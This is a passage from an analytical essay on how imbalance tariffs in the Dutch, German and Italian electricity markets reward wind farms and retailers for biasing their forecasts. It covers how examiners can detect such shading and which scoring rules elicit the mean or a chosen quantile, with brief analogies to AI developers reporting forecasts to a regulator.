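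With a day-ahead price of €60 and an expected imbalance price of €62, the owner of the 50 MWh farm expects to earn €50 more by filing zero than by filing its mean of 25 MWh. If it expects an imbalance price of €58 instead, it expects to earn €50 more by filing 50 MWh. A €4 change in the expected imbalance price therefore moves the most profitable programme from zero to full capacity, even though the weather forecast is the same. If the owner expects the two prices to be equal, every programme from 0 to 50 MWh has the same expected revenue, so it neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. Dent and colleagues note that traders who exploit any gap between the prices should push them towards this point.

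*Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (Browell, 2017) reaches the same all-or-nothing result with a rule based on the state of the grid. The owner estimates the probability that the grid will be short of power, then files zero if that probability is above a threshold and 50 MWh otherwise. With an upward price of €120, a downward price of €25 and a day-ahead price of €60, the threshold is 35/95, or 37%.

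Here the 37% is a cut-off for a belief about the whole grid, rather than the level of a quantile of the farm's output, as it was earlier. The owner does not need to forecast its own wind. Browell observes that such a market gives wind farms only a weak incentive to forecast their output accurately.

Forecasts of output become useful again only when the owner limits its risk. Bruninx and colleagues do this by capping the expected squared error. If the farm files its mean forecast, this error equals the variance of the forecast, about 142 in the example. With a cap of 242, the owner may file up to 10 MWh above or below the mean, since 10 is the square root of the difference between the cap and the variance. It then files 15 MWh when it expects a high imbalance price and 35 MWh when it expects a low one. The output forecast determines the midpoint between these two filings, while the price outlook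 still determines which one the owner chooses.

Dual pricing rewards a firm for reporting a quantile that may be far from the middle of its forecast. Pinson recommends dual pricing to anyone who wants truthful offers, because a firm then earns most if it has no imbalance. That is correct once the output is known, but before then the firm has to choose among possible errors. Still, a reader can learn something about the firm's beliefs about its output from a quantile, and nothing from a programme of zero or full capacity.

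### Mostly one price, sometimes two

Browell counts the Netherlands among the single-price markets, which is right for three of the four regulation states. The owner has to average over all four states to find the best report in the Dutch system. Suppose the day-ahead price is €80 and state 2 occurs in 10% of quarter-hours, with a shortage price of €200 and a surplus price of −€20. The other 90% of quarter-hours each have a single price.

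In state 2, a surplus costs €100 per MWh and a shortage €120. If this state occurs in 10% of quarter-hours, it adds €10 to the average cost per MWh of a surplus and €12 to that of a shortage. If the single price averages €80 in the other quarter-hours, they add nothing, and the level is 10/22. If it averages €85, a shortage costs €5 more in each of them and a surplus €5 less. Weighting that €5 by 90% gives €4.50, so the average shortage cost rises to €16.50 and the average surplus cost falls to €5.50. The table also gives the best programme for the 50 MWh wind farm.

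| Average single price | Unit cost of a surplus | Unit cost of a shortage | Level | Best programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €10.00 | €12.00 | 45% | 19.1 MWh |
| €85 | €5.50 | €16.50 | 25% | 15.0 MWh |
| €90 | €1.00 | €21.00 | 5% | 10.9 MWh |

Each extra euro in the average single price lowers the level by about four percentage points. Above roughly €91, a surplus earns money on average, so the best programme is zero; below about €67, a shortage does, so the best programme is full capacity. The prices in the previous section's example were already outside this range. The average unit cost of a surplus was −€7.75, so an owner who believed those averages should have filed zero.

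State 2, in which both errors cost money, keeps the report away from the extremes. With the single price at €85, the level is 2% if state 2 occurs in 5% of quarter-hours, 25% if it occurs in 10% and 36% if it occurs in 20%. On a day like the worst ones that Netbeheer Nederland described, with state 2 in 75% of quarter-hours, the level would be 45%, and a few euros' difference in the single price would hardly matter. TenneT tries to keep state 2 rare, but those quarter-hours make a firm's programme depend on its forecast of output.

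This makes Dutch programmes hard to interpret. Someone who sees the farm's owner file 15 MWh cannot tell whether the owner expects little wind or a high imbalance price. To work out what the owner believes about the wind, they would have to know what prices the owner expects and how often the owner expects state 2.

### When the firm moves the price

The results so far assume that the firm is a price-taker, meaning that its programme and output do not affect prices, that it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average earnings, and that prices are statistically independent of its output. None of these assumptions is exactly true of a large wind farm.

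A farm that files zero and then delivers 25 MWh in a quarter-hour adds an average of 100 MW to the grid's surplus, which lowers the imbalance price it receives. Suppose the day-ahead price is €60, the imbalance price would be €62 if the farm had no imbalance, and each MWh of surplus from the farm lowers the imbalance price by €0.10. Filing zero then earns €12.50 less on average than filing the mean of 25 MWh. The most profitable programme is 15 MWh, which earns €10 more on average than filing the mean.

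In this example the cost of an error grows with the square of its size, since a larger error also worsens the price on every MWh. The mean therefore becomes the natural reference point, as it is for the squared-error score in the first section. If the imbalance price without the farm's error were also €60, the farm would do best to file exactly its mean. A firm large enough to move the price can therefore have more reason than a small firm to file an honest central estimate.

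Bruninx and colleagues tested the effect with data from a Belgian offshore wind farm for the first half of 2024. They recalculated the imbalance price from the balancing bids that firms had submitted, to see how each strategy would have changed it. With prices held at their historical values, bolder strategies earned more, and the all-or-nothing strategy earned the most. When they included the farm's own effect on the price, the all-or-nothing strategy lost money over the half-year. A much more cautious version still earned more than filing the point forecast.

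This is because the farm's capacity was more than 100 MW, while the Belgian system imbalance stayed within 100 MW in either direction almost 58% of the time. The farm could therefore turn a shortage into a surplus by trying to profit from it. The researchers also gave the farm perfect knowledge of the historical prices, so a real owner would probably have done worse.

Small farms can run into the same trouble together. Jónsson, Ryan and colleagues (2012) point out in *Risk Averse Bidding of Wind Power* that if many small farms adopt one strategy and the wind affects them all alike, their combined deviation can cause the direction in which they all deviate to be penalised. A large producer can calculate its own effect on the price, but a small one has to guess what the others will do, so it faces a game theory problem rather than a simple calculation.

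### When prices follow the wind

Pinson considers it reasonable to treat a wind farm's output and the direction of the penalty as independent, because wind is only one of several causes of system imbalance. This is doubtful in the Dutch market, at least for the most expensive quarter-hours, because mistaken weather forecasts have been the main cause of large shortages.

Dent and colleagues show how to adapt the rule. The owner still balances the cost of raising the programme against the saving, but uses the unit costs it expects at each level of output. For the farm with 3 to 9 MW, the best report is 6 MW if both errors cost €10 on average. If a shortage instead costs €15 when output is in the lower half of the range and €5 when it is in the upper half, the average is still €10, but shortages occur mostly when output is low and they are expensive. The best report then falls to 5.4 MW, the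 40% quantile.

Surpluses can have the opposite effect. If they cost €5 when there is little wind and €15 when there is a lot, the owner also has reason to file more. In this example the two effects cancel out, and the best report returns to 6 MW. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly each penalty varies with the wind. Dent and colleagues expect shortages to matter more when the cost of power from other plants rises ever more steeply with demand, because a lack of wind then raises prices more than an excess lowers them. The owner should then file less than the simple rule suggests.

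Under pure single pricing the problem disappears, because the term that multiplies price by output, P × W, does not contain the programme. A farm that produces most when prices are low earns less, but its best report is still zero or full capacity.

### When the owner fears losses

An owner who dislikes risk may give up some average income to avoid bad outcomes. A common way to model this is conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. If the owner maximises average revenue over the worst 80% of cases, and considers the risk of low output but not of volatile prices, the formula of Dent and colleagues multiplies the level by 0.8. With the 2002 averages, the level drops from 73% to 58%, and the best report for the farm that produces 3 to 9 MW drops from 7.38 to 6.51 MW.

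At a share of about 68%, the level would be 50%, so the owner would file its median. Its report would look unbiased, even though the tariff was raising it and caution was lowering it by the same amount.

Whether risk aversion lowers the report depends on what the owner is afraid of. Jónsson and colleagues illustrate this with a wind farm whose output is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 MWh. The day-ahead price is €20, a shortage costs the farm €30 per MWh and a surplus earns it €10 per MWh. An owner who maximises average revenue files 4.5 MWh. An owner who looks only at the worst tenth of revenues files zero, because the farm then never has to pay for a shortage. If it filed 4.5 MWh and there was no wind, it would lose €45.

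But an owner who wants to limit the worst imbalance cost, measured against a perfect forecast, files 4.5 MWh again, because the largest possible errors in each direction then cost the same. Jónsson and colleagues suggest that guarding against low revenue may suit a company that owns only wind turbines, while limiting the worst imbalance cost may suit a trading desk within a larger firm. Two firms with identical forecasts and the same dislike of risk could thus file different reports under the same tariff.

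*Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) shows that the effect of risk aversion can reverse among buyers who are unsure of the distribution of demand. More risk-averse buyers order less, as expected, when goods are expensive relative to their selling price, but they may rationally order more when goods are cheap.

For wind farms, all of this may matter little in practice. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, and good and bad luck largely cancel out over that many, so Dent and colleagues doubt that owners should be risk-averse about any single one. They see a greater long-run danger in a systematically wrong forecast distribution, because that error never averages out. An AI developer that forecasts the results of one or two models a year has far fewer chances for luck to even out, so its attitude to risk could affect its reports much more.

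## Testing whether forecasters bias their reports, and what electricity markets show

The quantile a forecaster has been reporting can be estimated from the share of past outcomes that fell below the reports. If a wind farm's owner files the median every day, output should fall below the programme on about half of the days. If the owner files the 73% quantile, which the average Dutch prices of 2002 rewarded, this should happen on about 73% of days. Both figures assume that the owner does not adjust the turbines to match the programme.

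An examiner can compare this share with the level the regulator requested and the level the tariff rewards. Suppose a regulator requests the median under a tariff that rewards the 73% quantile. A share near 50% suggests that the forecaster reported the median, and a share near 73% suggests that it reported the quantile that paid best. If the share is 60%, the forecaster may have cautiously shifted its reports only part of the way toward the 73% quantile, or it may have misjudged the tariff.

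The examiner has to calculate the rewarded level for the period in which the forecasts were due. In the four quarters of 2002, the Dutch averages rewarded levels of 98%, 89%, 51% and 52%. An owner who followed these levels would have had a shortage in about 73% of the year's quarter-hours, and so would an owner who filed the 73% quantile all year. To tell them apart, the examiner has to count shortages separately for each quarter. ECN's *Wind power predictions analysis. Part. 1* (2002) describes Dutch imbalance prices from February 2001 to January 2002 as low at night and rising between 7:00 and 20:00, with different patterns for weekends and for each month. An owner who knew this could have shaded differently at noon and at midnight, and a yearly count would not have shown the difference.

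### Inferring the penalties from the errors

Economists face a harder version of this problem when they study forecasters such as the IMF, because nobody has published the penalties these forecasters face for errors. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, use the forecasts and outcomes to estimate the penalties under which those forecasts would have been rational. Their method does not require access to the model that produced the forecasts.

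Let e be the outcome minus the report. The method assumes that the forecaster loses α × |e|^p when the outcome is above the report and (1 − α) × |e|^p when it is below, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, errors of the same size in either direction cause the same loss. If p is 1, the loss is proportional to the size of the error, as under a tariff with fixed unit costs, and the forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the α-quantile. If p is 2, the loss grows with the square of the error.

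A forecaster who minimises its expected loss chooses its reports so that this expression is zero on average:

(B − α) × |e|^(p − 1)

Here B is 1 if the outcome falls below the report and 0 otherwise. The estimate of α is the value that makes the product average zero over the whole record. If p is 1, the second factor drops out and the estimate is the share of outcomes below the report. If p is 2, the estimate is the share of the total absolute error that comes from those outcomes.

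The choice of p can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three outcomes were each 1 MWh below the report and a fourth was 6 MWh above it. With p = 1, the estimate is 75%, so the forecaster seems to mind surpluses more than shortages. With p = 2, it is 3/9, or 33%, so the forecaster seems to mind shortages more. A regulator that sets the tariff has an advantage over someone studying the IMF because it knows which form applies.

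Even with the right form, an examiner can infer only the ratio of the two penalties from the record, because unit costs of €35 and €60 lead to the same report as €70 and €120. The examiner also cannot tell from the estimate whether the forecaster was responding to the tariff, its own fear of losses or an outside stake.

### Shading or poor forecasting

When p is 1 and the examiner has only the count, some value of α always fits perfectly. A share of 73% fits a forecaster with an excellent model who deliberately reports the 73% quantile equally as well as one who honestly reports what it takes to be the median but whose model runs too high. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that the usual tests of rationality have little power to separate these explanations, because they assume symmetric penalties and go wrong when penalties are even slightly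 asymmetric.

The examiner can look for patterns in the errors. A rational forecaster uses everything it knows, so the expression above should still average zero when multiplied by any number the forecaster knew beforehand. Statisticians call such numbers instruments. In a study of oil-price forecasts, Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann used a constant, the previous forecast error and the previous oil price, in four combinations. Each instrument adds a condition that the same α has to meet, so with two or more instruments the examiner can test the assumption of rationality.

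Take a forecaster with 100 reports and 73 outcomes below them. The estimate of α is 73%, with a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a level of 50% is out of the question. Now split the record by what happened the time before:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the report, after an outcome below | 53 of 73 (73%) | 62 of 73 (85%) |
| Below the report, after an outcome above | 20 of 27 (74%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |

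Forecaster A's errors have no pattern, which is what steady shading would produce. Forecaster B tends to repeat its last error, although it could have seen that error and corrected for it. No single level fits both rows of B's record, so B probably forecasts badly, whether or not it also shades.

A changing tariff can make a skilled forecaster look like B. An owner who followed the rewarded levels of 2002 would have had almost nothing but shortages until March and about as many surpluses as shortages after June. The owner's errors would have clustered, and an examiner who assumed a constant α would have mistaken good trading for bad forecasting. Patton and Timmermann developed tests for cases where the forecaster's penalties are unknown, but an examiner who assumes less about the penalties has to assume more about how the outcomes behave.

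A forecaster with a constant flaw in its model looks like one that deliberately biases its reports. *Short-term output prediction owEz* (Brand, 2008) followed the offshore wind farm at Egmond aan Zee through the first half of 2007 and calculated what it would have paid if its programme had always equalled the forecast. That assumption rules out deliberate bias. On 2 January the forecast was 1,871 MWh and the farm produced 1,634 MWh, with 241 MWh of shortages and only 4 MWh of surpluses. Someone who saw many such days might conclude that the owner was afraid of surpluses, when the forecast was just too high.

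Brand estimated the systematic error in the wind-speed forecasts and removed it. With the original forecasts, paying another firm 11% of the day-ahead price to take over the farm's imbalance would have been cheaper than settling directly with TenneT. The correction reversed this, but it relied on measurements from the same six months, so the owner could not have applied it at the time. Brand and Kok also used measurements to correct their forecasts for a single turbine in 2001, adjusting them until shortages and surpluses were equally frequent. They noted that shortages would otherwise have been more common.

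An examiner can better separate the two explanations by comparing reports and outcomes before and after a tariff change, whether the examiner or someone else makes the change. A flaw in the weather model does not depend on the price of an error. If the share of outcomes below the report changes with the tariff while the forecasting method stays the same, shading is the likely cause.

### How many forecasts the count needs

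Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a forecaster reports its median or its 73% quantile. It accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest forecaster and wants an 80% chance of catching one that reports the 73% quantile. If p is now the level that the forecaster actually reports, the number of independent forecasts needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.73 this gives 35 forecasts. The examiner would reject the hypothesis that the forecaster reports the median if at least 24 or at most 11 of the 35 outcomes fell below the reported values. If the examiner decided beforehand to look only for reports that are too high, 28 forecasts would be enough.

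The number of forecasts needed rises quickly as the level approaches 50%. An examiner needs 194 forecasts to distinguish the median from a 60% quantile and 783 to distinguish it from a 55% quantile. In the third quarter of 2002, when the rewarded level was 51%, even an owner who followed the tariff exactly would have escaped detection, because the examiner would have needed about 19,600 independent forecasts and the quarter had only 8,832 quarter-hours.

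Those quarter-hours are not independent either. All 96 figures in a day's programme depend on much the same weather forecast, so if a storm arrives late, dozens of them are wrong in the same direction. Pinson and colleagues point out that wind power errors close together in time are correlated. An examiner that counts only one quarter-hour per day and treats different days as independent has its 35 forecasts after five weeks.

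A large change in the report may produce only a small change in the count. Brand and Kok tried to avoid shortages by multiplying their forecasts for the turbine near Medemblik by a fixed factor. They reported how often the turbine then had a surplus between June and September 2001. The last column applies the formula above to their results.

| Factor applied to the forecast | Quarter-hours with a surplus | Independent forecasts needed to detect it |
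|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 54.5% | 967 |
| 0.70 | 60.3% | 183 |
| 0.55 | 67.2% | 64 |
| 0.40 | 75.2% | 29 |

If an owner had cut every report by 15%, an examiner with one independent forecast a day would have needed more than two and a half years to notice. Forecasts for a single turbine are so uncertain that a 15% cut seldom changes whether the output falls above or below the report. Shading is hardest to detect when the forecaster is most uncertain, which is also when a given tariff moves the report furthest.

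An AI developer would need much longer. If it forecasts one result for each of two new models a year, 35 forecasts take more than 17 years. The regulator could ask ten questions about each model, but a model that is better than expected at one task will probably be better than expected at others. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and the wait is still almost ten years. At that correlation, even a thousand questions would be worth no more than two independent ones. Over so many years the developer's staff and forecasting methods would probably change, so the record would not describe a single forecaster.

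### What shading would have earned in 2002

Two simulations show how much a wind farm could have gained by shading its forecasts on the Dutch market. The better known is in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis, 2007). At the prices of 2002, a farm that filed its point forecast earned 86.99% of what perfect forecasts would have earned. It could have earned 92.1% by filing the quantile that the tariff rewarded, but its energy in imbalance would have risen from 40.55% to 55.46%. Shading therefore cut the losses from imperfect forecasts by almost two-fifths and increased the imbalance by more than a third.

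Pinson and colleagues had run a similar simulation a year earlier with three forecasting methods, and revenue rose by five to six percentage points with each. The table gives the imbalance for the best method as a percentage of the energy the farm produced over the year.

| Programme | Surplus | Shortage | Total imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 23.96% | 23.45% | 47.41% |
| Rewarded quantile | 15.73% | 45.75% | 61.48% |

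Shortages almost doubled, and a grid operator would have had to make up for them. The owner was still better off because surpluses, the more expensive error that year, fell by a third.

The gain must have come mostly from timing, because at the year's average costs of €10.93 for a surplus and €4.03 for a shortage, the imbalances in either row would have cost about €3.56 per MWh produced. The simulated owner knew each quarter's average costs in advance, so it could take on its extra shortages in the first half of the year, when they cost almost nothing. The simulation also treated the farm as too small to affect prices.

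These results show what would have paid, which is different from what firms did. No wind farm owner made a decision in either simulation.

The same is true of an earlier test of whether anyone could profit from trading between the two Dutch markets. Boogert and Dupont (2005) write in *On the effectiveness of the anti-gaming policy* that the Dutch regulator had introduced dual pricing to prevent such trading. On the day-ahead market, a trader could sell power it did not have and settle the shortage with TenneT, or do the reverse. Boogert and Dupont calculated what these strategies would have earned at past prices. The strategies rarely made a profit on average, and when they did, the possible losses were many times larger than that profit.

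This is consistent with the simulations because the two kinds of firm start from different positions. A trader with no power plant can avoid all imbalance by staying out of the market. If a surplus and a shortage both cost money on average, as they did in 2002, it has no reason to create either. A wind farm will have imbalances whatever it files, and it gains by biasing its reports so that more of those imbalances fall in the cheaper direction. A tariff can therefore deter pure speculation and still reward biased reports from anyone who is genuinely uncertain.

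### Why a low penalty is not a sign of accuracy

In ECN's own tests, a less accurate programme cost less. Brand and Kok compared ways to fill in a programme for the Medemblik turbine between June 2001 and April 2002. One was to use ECN's weather-based forecasts, and another was to file the same figure for every quarter-hour, such as 20% of the turbine's capacity. The constant programme caused about 30% more imbalance than the best forecast, but by the end of the period it had cost 35% less.

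Brand and Kok called this result unexpected and attributed it to the fact that imbalance prices can be negative as well as positive. ECN's *Wind power predictions analysis. Part. 2* (2002), the study behind the comparison, concludes that imbalance cost is "not a good criterion" for choosing a method because it does not represent how much imbalance the turbine causes. The study still recommends the weather forecast.

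The way ECN measured cost may explain part of the surprise. Brand and Kok took what the owner paid TenneT for shortages and subtracted what it received for surpluses, but left out the income from selling the programme itself. By that measure, an owner who filed a programme of zero all year would have seemed to do best of all. Its turbine would have produced 1,840 MWh of surplus, for which TenneT would have paid about €51,500 at the average surplus price of €28 per MWh. That payment is income from selling electricity, and the owner could have earned €55,200 for the same output at a day-ahead price of €30 per MWh. When a constant programme is too low in windy months, some of the owner's electricity income is likewise counted as a reduction in imbalance costs. The constant programme was the more expensive one until about halfway through the test, so the result also depends on when the test ended.

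The simulations for 2002 show that ECN's conclusion holds even with a better measure of cost. The total penalty is a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy, because a forecaster with large errors in the direction with the lower penalty can pay less than one with small errors in both directions. To judge accuracy, an examiner has to look at the errors themselves.

The Medemblik figures also help explain why Brand and Kok told wind producers in 2003 to avoid shortages first, although a surplus had cost more on average in 2002. They used prices from 2001, when the average imbalance price was €48 for a shortage and €28 for a surplus. At those prices, a shortage was the more expensive error as long as the day-ahead price averaged less than €38. If it was near €30, as in 2002, a shortage cost about €18 and a surplus about €2, and the rewarded level was only 10%. An owner who filed low numbers in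 2002 because of the 2001 prices would have shaded in the wrong direction, since the rewarded level was 73% that year.

Brand and Kok also tested the more extreme strategy of filing the lower bound of the forecast to avoid shortages. The turbine was supposed to exceed this output with 97.5% certainty, but it fell short in 20% of quarter-hours, though never by more than 2.5% of its capacity. A correct 2.5% quantile would have produced shortages in only 2.5% of quarter-hours. An examiner who counted the shortages would have concluded that the owner was reporting its 20% quantile. When the forecast distribution is wrong, the quantile an owner means to report can differ widely from the one it actually reports.

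### Slight surpluses in the Netherlands and Germany

There is less evidence on what firms actually did. Van der Veen, Abbasy and Hakvoort compared the Dutch and German systems from May to December 2009. On average, a Dutch firm lost €5.00 per MWh of shortage and gained €1.30 per MWh of surplus, relative to the day-ahead price. The Dutch system as a whole had a surplus in 52.5% of quarter-hours. The researchers concluded that firms "over-contract" a little, buying more power than they expect to need or selling less than they expect to produce, because a shortage is the greater risk.

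Dutch firms ran a surplus on average, as the incentive would lead them to, but it was much smaller than expected. If a surplus earns money on average, a small, risk-neutral wind farm should report a forecast of zero. If many firms had done this, the surplus would have been enormous. It actually averaged 6 MW, while the imbalance in a typical quarter-hour was around 80 MW in one direction or the other. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that most firms stick to a simple routine, because gains and losses roughly cancel out over time and no firm knows what the others will do. Firms may also have responded to the incentive until the extra surpluses removed most of the profit.

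Even the small surplus is uncertain evidence. It is a total for the whole country, so it could come from many firms leaning slightly towards a surplus or a few leaning heavily. A share of 52.5% would be clearly different from 50% if the 23,520 quarter-hours were independent, but the difference could easily be chance if each day amounted to only four independent observations.

In the German area run by the grid operator Amprion, the system had a surplus in 58.4% of quarter-hours, much more often than in the Netherlands. Yet a surplus there cost an average of €0.60 per MWh and a shortage earned the same amount, so firms tended towards the slightly unprofitable side. To explain this, Van der Veen and colleagues point to the size of the possible losses. A firm that was short when the whole area was short lost about €77 per MWh, while a firm with a surplus when the area had a surplus lost about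 €56. A cautious firm might therefore prefer a surplus even if it costs a little on average. But frequent surpluses lower the average price, so the averages are partly a result of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### Italy's change from one price to two

Italy provides better evidence because its regulator changed the tariff. Until August 2016, electricity retailers paid or received a single imbalance price. After that, this price applied only to deviations of up to 15% of the programme. Larger deviations came under a form of dual pricing in which a firm could at best get the day-ahead price, so an error that helped the system no longer earned a bonus.

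Clò and Fumagalli (2019), in *The effect of price regulation on energy imbalances*, studied hourly data from January 2015 to May 2017. To separate deliberate deviations from honest mistakes about how much electricity customers would use, they compared the retailers' imbalance with the errors in the grid operator's own forecast of consumption. The operator faces the same weather and holidays, but imbalance prices give it no reason to bias its forecast. This difference-in-differences design measures how much the gap between the two groups changed when the rule changed.

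Italy has two settlement zones, and the figures below are for the southern one. A positive average means that the retailers bought more than their customers used, or that the operator's forecast was too high.

| MWh per hour | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers' imbalance, average | 285 | 26 |
| Operator's forecast error, average | 19 | 37 |
| Retailers' imbalance, standard deviation | 1,263 | 676 |
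| Operator's forecast error, standard deviation | 557 | 503 |

Before the change, retailers bought far too much on average. Afterwards their average error was about as small as the operator's. Clò and Fumagalli estimate that the change reduced the gap between the two by 284 MWh per hour, with a standard error of 47, which is enough to close it. The standard deviation of the retailers' imbalance also fell by almost half, while that of the operator's errors fell by only a tenth. This matters because an average near zero could hide large deviations in both directions.

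Buying too much had been profitable. In the earlier period, the upward price averaged about €108 and the downward price about €12, and the zone had a surplus in 54% of hours. These figures imply an expected single price of about €56, compared with a day-ahead price of €47, so a retailer would have earned about €9 on each extra MWh it bought and did not use. The same calculation for the period after the change gives about €11. Under a single price, the incentive to buy too much would therefore have been at least as strong as before, so a narrower price gap cannot explain why the retailers stopped.

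Clò and Fumagalli also found that, under the single price, retailers reacted to the previous day's prices. The surplus was about 19 MWh smaller when the day-ahead price had been €1 higher, and about 11 MWh larger when the downward price had been €1 higher. A profit-seeking firm would adjust in the same directions. The estimates fall to less than 1 MWh per euro when the calculation includes the imbalances of the preceding 72 hours, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

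One serious reservation is that retailers may have changed their behaviour because they feared sanctions. On 24 June 2016, five weeks before the new prices began, the regulator opened proceedings against several firms with unusual imbalances. The data cannot separate this fear from the prices as a cause, because both would have affected the same firms in the same way.

The other reservation is that the gap appears to have grown in the north of the country. When Clò and Fumagalli combine both zones, the estimated reduction falls from 284 MWh, the figure for the south, to 57 MWh. The two zones contribute the same number of hours, so this average implies that the gap in the north grew by about 170 MWh. Clò and Fumagalli treat the combined result as confirmation because the reduction is still statistically significant, but if dual pricing alone had stopped retailers from deliberately running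 surpluses, it should have done so in both zones.

The Italian study is still the strongest evidence here that firms move their programmes when the tariff gives them a reason to. Clò and Fumagalli describe it as the first to find that different pricing rules affect what market parties actually do, since earlier researchers had mostly tested hypothetical strategies against past or artificial prices. Great Britain made the opposite change in November 2015, when it replaced two imbalance prices with one. If the Italian result is general, deliberate imbalances in Britain should have grown after that date. Comparing firms' positions before and after the change would be a good test of this.

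## Choosing a score when errors in one direction cost more

After Italy changed its imbalance prices, retailers in the south stopped buying far more electricity than their customers used. This suggests that forecasters will report whichever number they expect to score best, so a designer should look for a score that rewards reporting the quantity the designer wants. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a score consistent for a quantity, such as the mean or the median, if no other report has a better expected score.

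### Naming the quantity first

A designer can either publish the score and let forecasters work out the best number to report, roughly as TenneT does, or ask for a specific quantity and choose a score that is consistent for it. Gneiting complains that people often do neither, asking for "a forecast" and then comparing the answers by whatever measure is customary in their field.

Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price to show how the wrong score can favor an uninformed forecaster. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked always reported the true mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. The statistician lost on absolute error despite reporting the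 correct mean, because that score is lowest on average for forecasts of the median, and the mean of this price was more than twice its median.

The same thing happens with the hypothetical wind farm, whose output is as likely to fall between 10 and 20 MWh as between 20 and 50 MWh. The table gives the report with the lowest expected penalty under each of six scores.

| Score | Quantity it is consistent for | Best report |
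|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 25.0 MWh |
| Absolute error | Median | 20.0 MWh |
| €35 per MWh of surplus, €60 per MWh of shortage | 37% quantile | 17.4 MWh |
| Squared error, weighted 35 for a surplus and 60 for a shortage | An expectile | 22.3 MWh |
| Error as a percentage of the outcome | A median that gives low outcomes extra weight | 16.5 MWh |
| Error as a percentage of the forecast | A median that gives high outcomes extra weight | 31.6 MWh |

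The percentage scores are popular with businesses. In two surveys from 2006 and 2007 that Gneiting cites, about 45% of respondents measured errors as a percentage of the outcome. This measure favors low reports, although it looks neutral, because the error can't exceed 100% for an underestimate but has no limit for an overestimate. The owner would file 16.5 MWh, which is even lower than its best report under the openly lopsided tariff of €35 and €60.

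### The Dutch tariff as a pinball loss

Write x for the report and y for the outcome. The pinball loss at level α is

- α × (y − x) if the outcome is above the report,
- (1 − α) × (x − y) if it is below.

A tariff of €35 for a surplus and €60 for a shortage equals €95 times the pinball loss at level 35/95, or about 37%. By the same argument that gave the best programme earlier, the pinball loss is consistent for the quantile at its level, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting their 37% quantile. Under this tariff, a forecaster asked for the mean therefore has an incentive to report the 37% quantile instead when the two differ.

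The quantile level implied by the Dutch tariff changes every quarter-hour, but a regulator that sets its own penalties per unit of error can announce one level in advance and ask forecasters for that quantile.

The designer can also penalize errors more heavily in a range that matters to it. The pinball loss stays consistent for the same quantile if the designer stretches the scale on which it measures errors, as long as it uses the same stretched scale for surpluses and shortages. Suppose each MWh of output below 15 MWh counts as three. If the owner files 17.4 MWh and delivers 12, its shortage now counts as 11.4 MWh instead of 5.4, and the penalty rises from €324 to €684. The best report is still 17.4 MWh, because stretching the scale does not change how likely the output is to fall on either side of the report.

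### Expectiles, and an uneven score for the mean

With a pinball loss, the best report depends only on how often the outcome falls on each side of it. If one large error is worse than several small ones, a designer may prefer to square the errors and then weight them by direction. The best report is then an expectile, the point where the average surplus times its weight equals the average shortage times its weight. For the wind farm with weights of 35 and 60, the expectile is 22.3 MWh. At that point, the average surplus is 6.4 MWh and the average shortage is 3.7 MWh (counting outcomes on the other side as zero), and 35 × 6.4 is about equal to 60 × 3.7.

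If the upper half of the owner's forecast ran from 20 to 40 MWh instead of 20 to 50, the 37% quantile would not change, but the expectile would drop to 20.5 MWh. The expectile therefore reflects how bad the extremes are, but few people can interpret one. A minister can understand "Output has a 37% chance of falling below this", but there is no equivalent sentence for an expectile.

If the designer wants the mean, it might seem that the penalties must be equal in both directions, but this is not so. Consider the penalty

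y/x − ln(y/x) − 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the farm delivers 25 MWh, a report of 15 costs 0.156 and a report of 35 costs only 0.051, so an underestimate of 10 MWh is about three times as expensive as an overestimate of the same size. Yet the owner's best report is still exactly its mean. When the owner raises x slightly, this penalty changes by (x − y)/x² per MWh, while the squared error changes by 2(x − y). The two expressions differ only by a factor that depends on the report and not on the outcome, so both average out to zero at the same x.

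Gneiting describes a family of scores that are consistent for the mean, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true mean. Gneiting cites a result by Savage that squared error and its multiples are the only scores in this family that give the same penalty when the forecast and the outcome are swapped. A designer can therefore penalize errors unevenly and still elicit the mean by choosing another score from this family. If the designer instead multiplies the squared error by a fixed factor in one direction, the best forecast to report is an expectile.

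### What one quantile leaves out

A single quantile says little about the rest of the forecast. Here are three forecasts for which the owner would file the same programme under the tariff of €35 and €60:

| Forecast of output | 10% quantile | 37% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farm's forecast, 10 to 50 MWh | 12.0 | 17.4 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| Evenly spread from 10 to 30 MWh | 12.0 | 17.4 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 |
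| Evenly spread from 17 to 18 MWh | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 17.5 |

Someone who sees only the filing of 17.4 MWh cannot tell whether the owner is nearly certain or thinks 44 MWh is possible. Asking for the median as well would not distinguish the first two forecasts, but asking for the 90% quantile would.

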